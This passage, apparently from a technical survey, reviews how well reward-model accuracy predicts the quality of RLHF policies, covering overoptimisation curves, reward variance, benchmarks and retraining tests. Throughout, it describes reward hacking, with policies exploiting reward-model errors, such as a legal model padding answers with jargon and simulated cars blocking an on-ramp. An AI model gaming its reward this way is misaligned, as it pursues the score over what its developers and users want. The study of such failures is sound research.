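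The guarantee is useful only for very accurate reward models. With a pairwise error of 0.02 per cent and 16 responses, its first term is about 0.03. With an error of 10 per cent and only five responses, that term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss in win rate, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

Small pairwise error gives no comparable guarantee about expected reward, because it counts mistakes without measuring how much reward each one loses. Suppose ordinary responses have true rewards between 0 and 1, but the harmful style has a reward of −1,000. Best-of-16 picks the style 0.16 per cent of the time, which lowers the win rate by at most 0.16 percentage points. But the expected reward falls by about 1.6, which is more than the difference between the best and worst ordinary responses.

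Sriraman and Block's proof uses a reward model that gives the same top score to, for example, a tenth of all responses. A small part of that group is worthless, and the rest is valuable. Since the scores are tied, no selection method can separate the two, so any method will sometimes choose a worthless response. Raising the value of the valuable responses increases the loss without limit while the pairwise error stays the same. The loss is unlimited only because the rewards are unlimited, and the loss that the proof guarantees can be as small as 1 per cent of the available reward.

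Sriraman and Block prefer win rate as a measure because nobody observes numerical rewards for open-ended responses. Win rate is reasonable for ordinary chat, but it would count a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as equal losses.

They also propose a safer version of best-of-n, which picks at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the responses. If M is 16 and the policy writes 10,000 responses, this version picks from the top 625. The harmful style then appears about 0.16 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for ordinary best-of-10,000. However, the responses that the reward model scores highest are also less likely to be chosen.

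Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like the n in best-of-n sampling. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about average error for policies trained with a KL penalty. Because the policy depends on the exponential of the learned reward, mild errors in high-reward regions can have large effects. In the paper's simplified setting, weakening the penalty brings the policy closer to the best responses but also amplifies these errors, so the performance guarantee is good only for a certain range of penalty strengths.

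### Overoptimisation curves

When a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes, its score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may earn high scores on new prompts too, but the score no longer tracks what the developer wants.

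The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward to label 100,000 pairs, and held out a tenth of them. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed these curves:

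- best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

In these formulas, α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using data with n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

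Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models hardly beat chance. Using four times as much data helped more than training four times on the same data, which gave no improvement. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but gave no more true reward at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

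The fall in true reward also helps identify the kind of error involved. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, with the true reward and the noise both normally distributed and equal in variance, each extra point of learned reward would bring half a point of true reward on average. True reward would rise more slowly than learned reward, but it would not fall. Since it did fall, the reward models' errors must have been worse than this among the responses that optimisation favoured.

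In 2022, Anthropic split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. A policy trained against one model at first scored higher on both, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This comparison can only reveal errors that the two models don't share, so it would miss a bias common to all the annotators.

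Optimising against an imperfect reward does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every true reward makes the scores wrong but leaves the ranking intact, so best-of-n does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

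In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) examined how preference data affect the peak by repeating the whole procedure four times. In each round, the latest policy generated new responses, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them, and a much smaller reward model was trained on the labels. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked best. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

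The small reward models learned from a standard pairwise loss in every round, so much of the original problem must have come from the data. New pairs from the latest policy include the responses it had learned to exploit. Part of the improvement may come from a larger dataset, since the most successful method also trained on more pairs each round.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of quantity directly. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, their theory says that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

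√(the smaller of log M and K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If rewards are independent and normally distributed, the data carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, so 500 times as much data raises the best gain by about 40 per cent. The formula also implies that K should grow with log M, so a developer who doubles the data can roughly double n in best-of-n.

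Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0 per cent, which is too close to tell which fits better. A straight line explained only 57 per cent. The pattern held when they added Bradley-Terry noise that flipped a third of the labels. They did not test human preferences or train policies by reinforcement learning.

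Limiting KL divergence does not guarantee safety in reinforcement learning. *Better Call Reward* (October 2026) trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The experiment concerns proxy rewards in general rather than pairwise training, but it fits a warning from Gao and colleagues that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while barely increasing KL divergence.

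## How well accuracy predicts the policy that results

In the worst case, a nearly perfect reward model can produce a terrible policy, but this doesn't show how the reward models developers actually train will perform. To find out, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models, train a policy on each, and check whether the more accurate models produce better policies. They usually summarise the result with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by policy quality, 0 when the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

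### Ten reward models that take turns as the true reward

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They also added the squared-score penalty (which the paper prints with the wrong sign). They then optimised a policy against each reward model in two ways: best-of-n with 1,280 responses per prompt, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs of true and learned rewards from only ten policies per method.

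Since nobody can compute regret for a language model, Wen and colleagues replace the best available policy with the one that results from training on the true reward with identical settings. Their normalised drop ratio is

(reward after training on the learned model − starting reward) / (reward after training on the true one − starting reward),

where all the rewards are averages of the true reward. If the starting policy earns 2, training on the true reward raises this to 6 and training on the learned reward raises it to 5, the ratio is 3/4. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, because it is the share of the possible gain that the policy keeps. It turns negative if training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

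Accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy still differed considerably. A developer choosing one reward model may care more about whether the most accurate one produces the best policy. Wen and colleagues measured this by averaging one divided by that policy's rank among the nine. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for reinforcement learning. It would be 0.5 if the most accurate model always led to the second-best policy, and 0.31 if the developer chose at random.

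These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts the resulting policy. Random label flips make a reward model worse in much the same way on all kinds of responses, so its accuracy will fall on almost any test pairs. When Wen and colleagues instead trained ten reward models on different amounts of data, the correlation for best-of-n was clearly lower than when they varied the size of the base model.

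A KL penalty may strengthen the link between accuracy and the resulting policy. In a separate set of runs, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05. But the main experiment, which used the same reward models and no penalty, gave 0.61, so much of the difference could be variation between training runs. The penalty also made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best policy, with the average falling from 0.52 to 0.40.

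### What accuracy should predict if errors are just noise

As the previous section explained, the true reward never falls if the learned reward is just the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The share of each extra point of learned reward that is real is then

d = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

Wen and colleagues calculate the relation between d and pairwise accuracy numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

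accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d) / π.

An accuracy of 75 per cent corresponds to d = 0.5, and 70 per cent to about 0.35. If errors were like this, a developer could work out from accuracy alone how much of a policy's apparent improvement to believe.

Some best-of-n results didn't fit this curve. The true reward hardly fell, however many responses the policy sampled, when it came from the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the learned models when it came from the model trained with 15 per cent of its labels flipped. Some pairs of learned and true rewards behaved differently in the two cases despite having similar accuracy, so their errors must have been of different kinds, which accuracy does not distinguish.

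### Choosing the test pairs

Wen and colleagues also varied the pairs on which they measured accuracy. Using responses from the model that would become the policy raised the rank correlation for reinforcement learning only from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. Accuracy on responses from Vicuna, an older and weaker model, predicted best-of-n results better than accuracy on the policy's own responses did.

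The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred response came from the middle of the range of true rewards and the rejected one from lower down. For reinforcement learning, it was most predictive when the preferred response came from the top of the range and the rejected one from the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to how far each method moves the policy. Reinforcement learning moved it further, so its policies produced more responses with high true rewards, and the reward model had to rank those correctly.

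For best-of-n, accuracy also predicted results better when both were measured on the same kind of prompt. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.72 for coding and 0.61 for mathematics, but only 0.29 between accuracy on ordinary chat and results on mathematics. This pattern broke down under reinforcement learning, where the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was only 0.15. A single policy learns from all the prompts together, so a reward model's mistakes on one kind of prompt can change how the policy answers another.

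The correlation for reinforcement learning weakened steadily as GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the test prompts, while the correlation for best-of-n was less affected.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. Part of that gain comes from having more data, but for a fixed total number of responses, it was still generally better to have more responses per prompt and fewer prompts. But when Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who sort the responses by noisy pairwise comparisons, and held the number of comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt gave quickly diminishing returns for best-of-n and no significant benefit for reinforcement learning.

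None of the alternative statistics tested, including several rank correlations from information retrieval and statistics, had a correlation above 0.69 with the results of either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Calibration, measured as the gap between predicted and observed choice probabilities, did worst, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning.

### Reward variance

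Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, looked for the missing factor in the way policies learn. For a given prompt and policy, they define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the policy writes:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)² = ½ × average of (score of y − score of y′)²,

where y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. Suppose the policy gives the panicking user the warm reply half the time and the blunt one otherwise. With scores of 1.8 and 0.6 the variance is 0.36. With scores of 1.21 and 1.20 it is 0.000025, although the ranking is the same.

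To see why this affects training, take the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each response and turns these numbers into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient training changes the number for response y at the rate

probability of y × (score of y − average score).

If every response the policy is likely to generate scores close to the average, all these rates are close to zero. A response with an unusual score also has a rate close to zero if the policy almost never generates it, because the rate is multiplied by the response's probability.

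Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for any language model that picks its next token from a softmax distribution, as language models normally do. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true and the learned reward, with or without a KL penalty. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, which is necessary because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training begins. The constant depends on the length of the responses and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, so the theorem doesn't give a usable estimate of the number of training steps.

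### A perfect ranker that teaches slowly

Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are, while accuracy depends only on their order, so a reward model can have high accuracy but low reward variance, or the reverse. For example, a policy might have four possible replies, three that it writes equally often and one, which is gibberish, that it almost never writes.

| Reply | True reward | Perfectly accurate model | Less accurate model |
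|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Excellent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The less accurate model ranks one of the six pairs wrong, yet at the start of training the true reward rises about 53 times as fast with it as with the perfectly accurate model. Both models' scores span the whole range from 0 to 1, but in the perfectly accurate model, nearly all of that range separates gibberish from everything else.

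Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. Training with another reward model, which gets almost every pair wrong, achieves the same gain in a time roughly proportional to 1 / (starting probability of some good response). This model scores that response far above the rest and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2 per cent. A more general version of the theorem covers nearly any two accuracy levels, so at almost every level, training raises the true reward quickly with some reward models and slowly with others.

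They also prove that which reward model is better can depend on the policy being trained. If one reward model singles out a response that policy A often writes and another singles out a response that policy B often writes, training with each is fast for its own policy and arbitrarily slow for the other. A leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't show this dependence.

These two theorems assume the simple policy with a separate number for each response, and exact gradients, which no one can compute for a language model. Multiplying all the scores by 50 would raise the variance by a factor of 2,500, but training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and the multiplication would amplify the noise in those estimates as much as the gradient itself. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern of their results.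 They suggest training reward models to leave wider margins, but have not shown how best to raise the variance.

### The experiment with Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the ArmoRM reward model as the true reward. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model that they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained five reward models with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy. The rest of the pairs came from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model kept the true reward's ranking but moved its scores closer together. They put the scores of all six models on a common scale.

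| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place by gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

Off-policy accuracy here means accuracy on the UltraFeedback responses. The gains are measured after one pass through the policy's training prompts. Razin and colleagues report rank correlations but not the ranks themselves, so the last column is a reconstruction. Only this order fits all the correlations they report.

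The Pearson correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. The average of reward variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. This makes sense because variance determines how fast training raises the reward model's score, and accuracy determines whether the true reward rises with it.

The negative figures rest on six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Among the other five, on-policy accuracy and reward variance rank the models in the same order, so they predict the gain equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Off-policy accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.3 among the same five. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can improve slowly even when its reward model ranks responses perfectly, but it doesn't show that variance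 predicts the gain from ordinarily trained reward models better than accuracy measured on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy and reward gain need not be negatively related with other sets of reward models.

For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the normalised drop ratio was above 1. This would be hard to explain by accuracy of any kind. The true reward had a variance of 0.256 for this policy, lower than that of any of the five trained models.

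A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. No reward model was best for every policy, and the most accurate one was not always the most effective. High variance did not guarantee effectiveness either. RM-Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the score it assigned. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

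### What accuracy still protects against

Razin and colleagues' theorems concern how fast the true reward rises early in training. Developers often stop after a few passes, so speed matters in practice, but the ranking of reward models can change if training continues. In the Pythia runs with learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did when the policy was trained on the true reward itself, and in some cases it began to fall. With more accurate reward models, the policy also typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from its starting point, which leaves less room for the overoptimisation described in the previous section.

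Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n, where only the order of scores matters. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning.

### Mistakes that do no harm

Pairwise accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, sorts reward errors by how they affect the true reward during policy gradient training. Some errors are harmless. If a response scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes that response less likely, and it makes little difference whether the score is slightly or far too low.

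Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes are also harmless early in training. With longer training, a rare response can take over the policy, as in the earlier example of a harmful style that makes up one in 10,000 responses. Shang and colleagues prove that a rare response has little influence up to a given time if its starting probability is below a threshold, but this threshold shrinks exponentially with that time. In the most favourable case that their formula covers easily, each extra unit of training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) divides the threshold by about 22,000. A developer can therefore rely on rarity to make these errors harmless only if training is brief.

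Some errors in a reward model even improve the policy. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre reply 60 per cent of the time, a bad one 39 per cent and an excellent one 1 per cent, with true rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.31. Under the rule above, training on the true reward raises the mediocre reply's parameter at a rate of 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114, and the excellent reply's at only 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069. The policy therefore shifts towards the mediocre reply first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre reply 0 prevents this, because only the excellent reply then scores above average. Yet this model would score lower on pairwise accuracy, because it fails to prefer the mediocre reply to the bad one.

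Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each mistake is. Across policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, these versions usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes weak. The analysis itself covers a single prompt and a simplified policy.

### Benchmarks that check their own predictions

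Makers of reward-model benchmarks have increasingly trained policies to test whether a higher score predicts a better policy. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early and unusually direct attempt. It introduced a benchmark built on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Nine reward models each chose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each model's choices became training pairs for tuning a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with direct preference optimisation. Visitors to the site then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies.

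Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best single predictor of those votes. Measures of whether a reward model could rank whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the votes. The correlation rose further, peaking at 0.80, when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area. Because they compared many statistics across nine reward models, the best statistic will look like a somewhat better predictor than it is.

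The design also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because each policy learned only which response its reward model had chosen or rejected, so the spacing of scores could not affect it. Results still varied a lot. Five of the nine reward models produced policies that scored 11 to 38 points above the original Llama model, and the other four produced policies that scored slightly below it. The policy with the lowest score was trained using Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a 340-billion-parameter model.

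Accuracy on other people's pairs predicted the resulting policy's quality much less well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies.

RewardBench 2, its 2025 successor, has one category that tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. The questions have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the test checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among right ones. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the benchmark strongly predicted results for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, higher scores helped only up to a point, and policies did about equally well with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model.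 If they didn't, the policy could turn out much worse, even with a high-scoring reward model. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' theorem that the best reward model depends on the policy, though sharing a base model could help for other reasons, such as the reward model having been trained on similar text.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Six reward models were used to guide a policy with half a billion parameters, and a larger language model graded the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance was only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, though the paper describes the link as strong. Both figures were higher than those for two earlier personalised benchmarks, which reached 0.14 at most.

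One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, accounts for most of the weakness in the correlations. It had by far the lowest accuracy, at about 54 per cent on average, yet produced the second-best policy by both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. With only six reward models, neither the low figures nor the high ones deserve much trust. Ma and colleagues give narrow error bars for each model's accuracy, but these reflect the number of test pairs and don't show how the correlation would change with another six models. The reinforcement learning runs, which had no KL penalty, were also erratic. The largest InternLM2 model ranked about 66 per cent of pairs correctly, but the grades of the policy trained with it fell from over 0.12 to below 0.01 in two of the three subject areas. With best-of-n, the same model improved on the starting policy in all three.

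Another benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), shows how much harder it is to pick the best response than to rank a pair. It has four replies in different styles for each of 1,097 tasks, along with prompts that each suit one of the replies. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the public model that the Rufus-Air recipe relies on, ranked 70.0 per cent of pairs correctly but picked the right reply from four only 49.2 per cent of the time. No model did better than 49.3 per cent on the four-way choice, where guessing would give 25. If a model's three comparisons with the wrong replies were independent, 70 per cent on pairs would give 34 per cent on the four-way choice. The actual score was higher, so mistakes tend to cluster on the same tasks.

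The 49.3 per cent figure was for Qwen3-235B, a general language model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank all four replies at once. Its pairwise accuracy was almost identical to Skywork's. But when they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, Qwen3-235B kept the same ranking across all three wordings only 16 per cent of the time, whereas Skywork did so 58 per cent of the time. Two reward models with equal accuracy could therefore give a policy very different signals for requests that mean the same thing. Zhou and Li did not train any policies, so whether the resulting policies would differ is an open question.

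### The wrong test or the wrong measure

A weak correlation between accuracy and policy quality can mean that developers measure accuracy on the wrong pairs, or that accuracy is the wrong metric. For best-of-n sampling, the choice of pairs explains most of the weakness. A reward model that performs poorly there must be misranking candidates that the test pairs did not represent, or making the few mistakes that do the most harm.

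In reinforcement learning, the right test pairs keep changing because the policy does. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tracked a small reward model's accuracy on pairs drawn from the current policy, in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. The model was accurate at first, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples near the current policy restored its accuracy there, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal. Accuracy was a good guide throughout, as long as it was measured on pairs from the current policy.

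Evidence from language models is mixed on how much it matters where accuracy is measured. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a far worse predictor of the trained policy than accuracy on the policy's own training prompts. In the Pythia experiment, measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses instead of UltraFeedback responses raises the rank correlation among the five trained reward models from −0.3 to 0.6. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the same change made little difference, probably because their reward models differed in the amount of random label noise, which lowers accuracy wherever it is measured. The Pythia reward models had learned from different kinds of responses, so each was accurate on different kinds. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so the Pythia experiment is the better guide to choosing among them.

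Even with better test pairs, the correlation for reinforcement learning stayed below 0.7 in all of Wen and colleagues' variations and was 0.6 among the five Pythia models. Some of the shortfall is noise from training runs, judging by the repeated runs with 0.48 and 0.61, and some is probably due to spacing. In robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship between reward accuracy and the performance of the trained policy, but it measures accuracy by the average absolute error in the predicted reward, which depends on spacing as well as order. For reward models trained on different data, the choice of test pairs looks like the larger problem, and the limits of ranking accuracy as a measure account for a smaller part of the weak correlation with reinforcement learning results. The studies are too small to put a percentage on either.

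## Testing transfer directly: retraining from scratch and distances between rewards

Accuracy is an indirect test of transfer, whichever pairs developers measure it on. The retraining test is more direct. Researchers freeze the reward model so that no new comparisons can correct it, train a randomly initialised policy on its scores, and evaluate that policy by the true reward.

The original policy's success is weak evidence of transfer, because in control tasks that policy usually learns at the same time as the reward model. If the policy exploits a mistake in the reward model, the next batch of comparisons will probably include the exploit, and annotators will mark it down. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) argues that a procedure whose reward can't train a second policy has really learned a policy, with the reward function only as an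 aid.

### More practice for the first policy

McKinney and colleagues ran the test in HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot earns reward for running forwards and receives a small penalty for large movements. Their reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. The labels came from the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward, so they contained no human bias.

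McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each total, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each finished reward model. When the original policies trained for longer, they earned more true reward, but the new policies earned less.

The likely reason is the mix of clips. In an example run with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips had high true reward, because the original policy was already performing well when most of them were recorded. In a run with 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range more evenly. A new policy starts with random movements, so it first needs guidance on behaviour that the 8-million-step data hardly contain. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it, for example by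 putting low-reward clips back into the data.

The effect did not appear on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent walks from one corner to another. Extra practice did not harm the retrained policies there, and they did slightly better than the originals. McKinney and colleagues suggest that on such a small grid the original policy either finds the best route in every round or explores too little for reward learning to work at all, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

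### False rewards in an unvisited room

A second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the outside room rarely appeared in the 2,500 comparisons. To retrain, McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training one by trial and error, so failed policy training can't explain a bad result.

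With a single reward model, the retrained policies were erratic across 20 seeds. Some did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then trained five reward models on resampled data and averaged their normalised scores. With the averaged scores, every retrained policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about equally well with one reward model or five, so evaluating only those policies would have missed the improvement.

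The single models had learned falsely high rewards in parts of the outside room. An optimal policy leads the agent to the highest reward anywhere on the grid, so one such error is enough to send it to the wrong place. Averaging several models makes the errors smaller. Suppose the errors in 200 unvisited cells are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest error would be about 2.7 on average with one model, but about 1.2 with five models averaged together, because averaging five independent errors divides their spread by √5. If the reward inside the room exceeds the typical outside score by 2, the single model usually sends the agent outside and the ensemble usually doesn't.

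This works only for errors that differ between the five models. If the labels had favoured the outside room, all five would have learned the same mistake. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their tasks have simple rewards, and that ensembles and shorter practice may not be the right remedies in larger tasks.

### Repaired rewards

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeated the test with more encouraging results. Their method uses preferences to learn a correction g, which it adds to a reward function written by a person. The tasks were simulations with known true rewards. In the traffic task, the written reward was the average speed of vehicles, and a policy trained on it made the self-driving cars block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody could merge.

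The training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss plus two regularisers. One penalises g² on both trajectories in pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The other penalises g² on only the preferred trajectory in pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. Lowering the reward of the worse behaviour therefore fixes a wrong ranking with less penalty than raising the reward of the better one. Without these regularisers, results were less stable and true returns were lower in all four tasks.

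Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested retraining by using the repaired rewards for traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns to train new policies with three random seeds. The new policies were near-optimal in all three tasks. When training continued well past the number of steps used during repair, the pandemic policy improved further, but the insulin policy deteriorated. The researchers therefore recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used. This is useful for reusing a reward in the same task, but the insulin policy's deterioration means that its reward was reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

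The written reward may explain much of the robustness. A network trained from scratch can give almost any score to behaviour missing from its data, whereas a repaired reward still reflects the rough judgement of the person who wrote the original. In a separate test on a small grid, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the written reward with a random neural network, and the method no longer reached near-optimal performance. But they retrained policies only on repaired rewards, not on rewards learned entirely from preferences, so the retraining experiment doesn't show how much the repair contributed.

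### The nearest tests on language models

For language models, the nearest equivalent is to train several pretrained policies on fixed reward models. Shang and colleagues did this with Qwen3 at 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion. A separate reward model served as the true reward for the two smaller policies, and a GPT model compared the largest policy before and after training. Razin and colleagues used the same kind of test and found that no reward model was best for every policy.

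*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies using frozen judges of the same size. It compared judges trained for the task with off-the-shelf ones, and rated the policies on an Elo scale, where a higher score means more wins against the other policies. When the judges gave only an answer, the policy peaked at 961 with the trained judge and at 476 with the off-the-shelf one. When the judges reasoned first, the policy with the trained judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. Which judge looks better therefore depends on when the developer stops training. The study also trained policies using checkpoints saved while the judge was learning, and found that the most accurate checkpoint does not necessarily produce the best policy.

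These tests leave out what made HalfCheetah hard, because a pretrained model already writes fluent replies and the reward model doesn't have to guide it from random text. Good results show that a reward model can steer another competent policy, which is what most developers need, but they give little evidence about whether its scores make sense far from ordinary text.

Cost is another obstacle, because each reward model needs its own training run. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, try to predict the outcome from policies that already exist. The idea follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the logarithm of a response's probability rises in proportion to its reward. Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ came from rewards r₁ and r₂, with the same starting point and penalty. The best policy for the reward 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ is then

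log π = 0.7 log π₁ + 0.3 log π₂ + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Hamidieh and colleagues found that policies often lie close to such combinations even when the rewards aren't linearly related. A prediction of this kind could help to screen many reward models cheaply. It would probably miss a new reward model's peculiar mistake, though, if none of the existing policies had learned to exploit anything like it.

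### Rewards that rely on the wrong feature

A retrained policy can also succeed for reasons that won't survive a change of environment. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward model has learned A, then C, then B. Every policy trained on it goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three.

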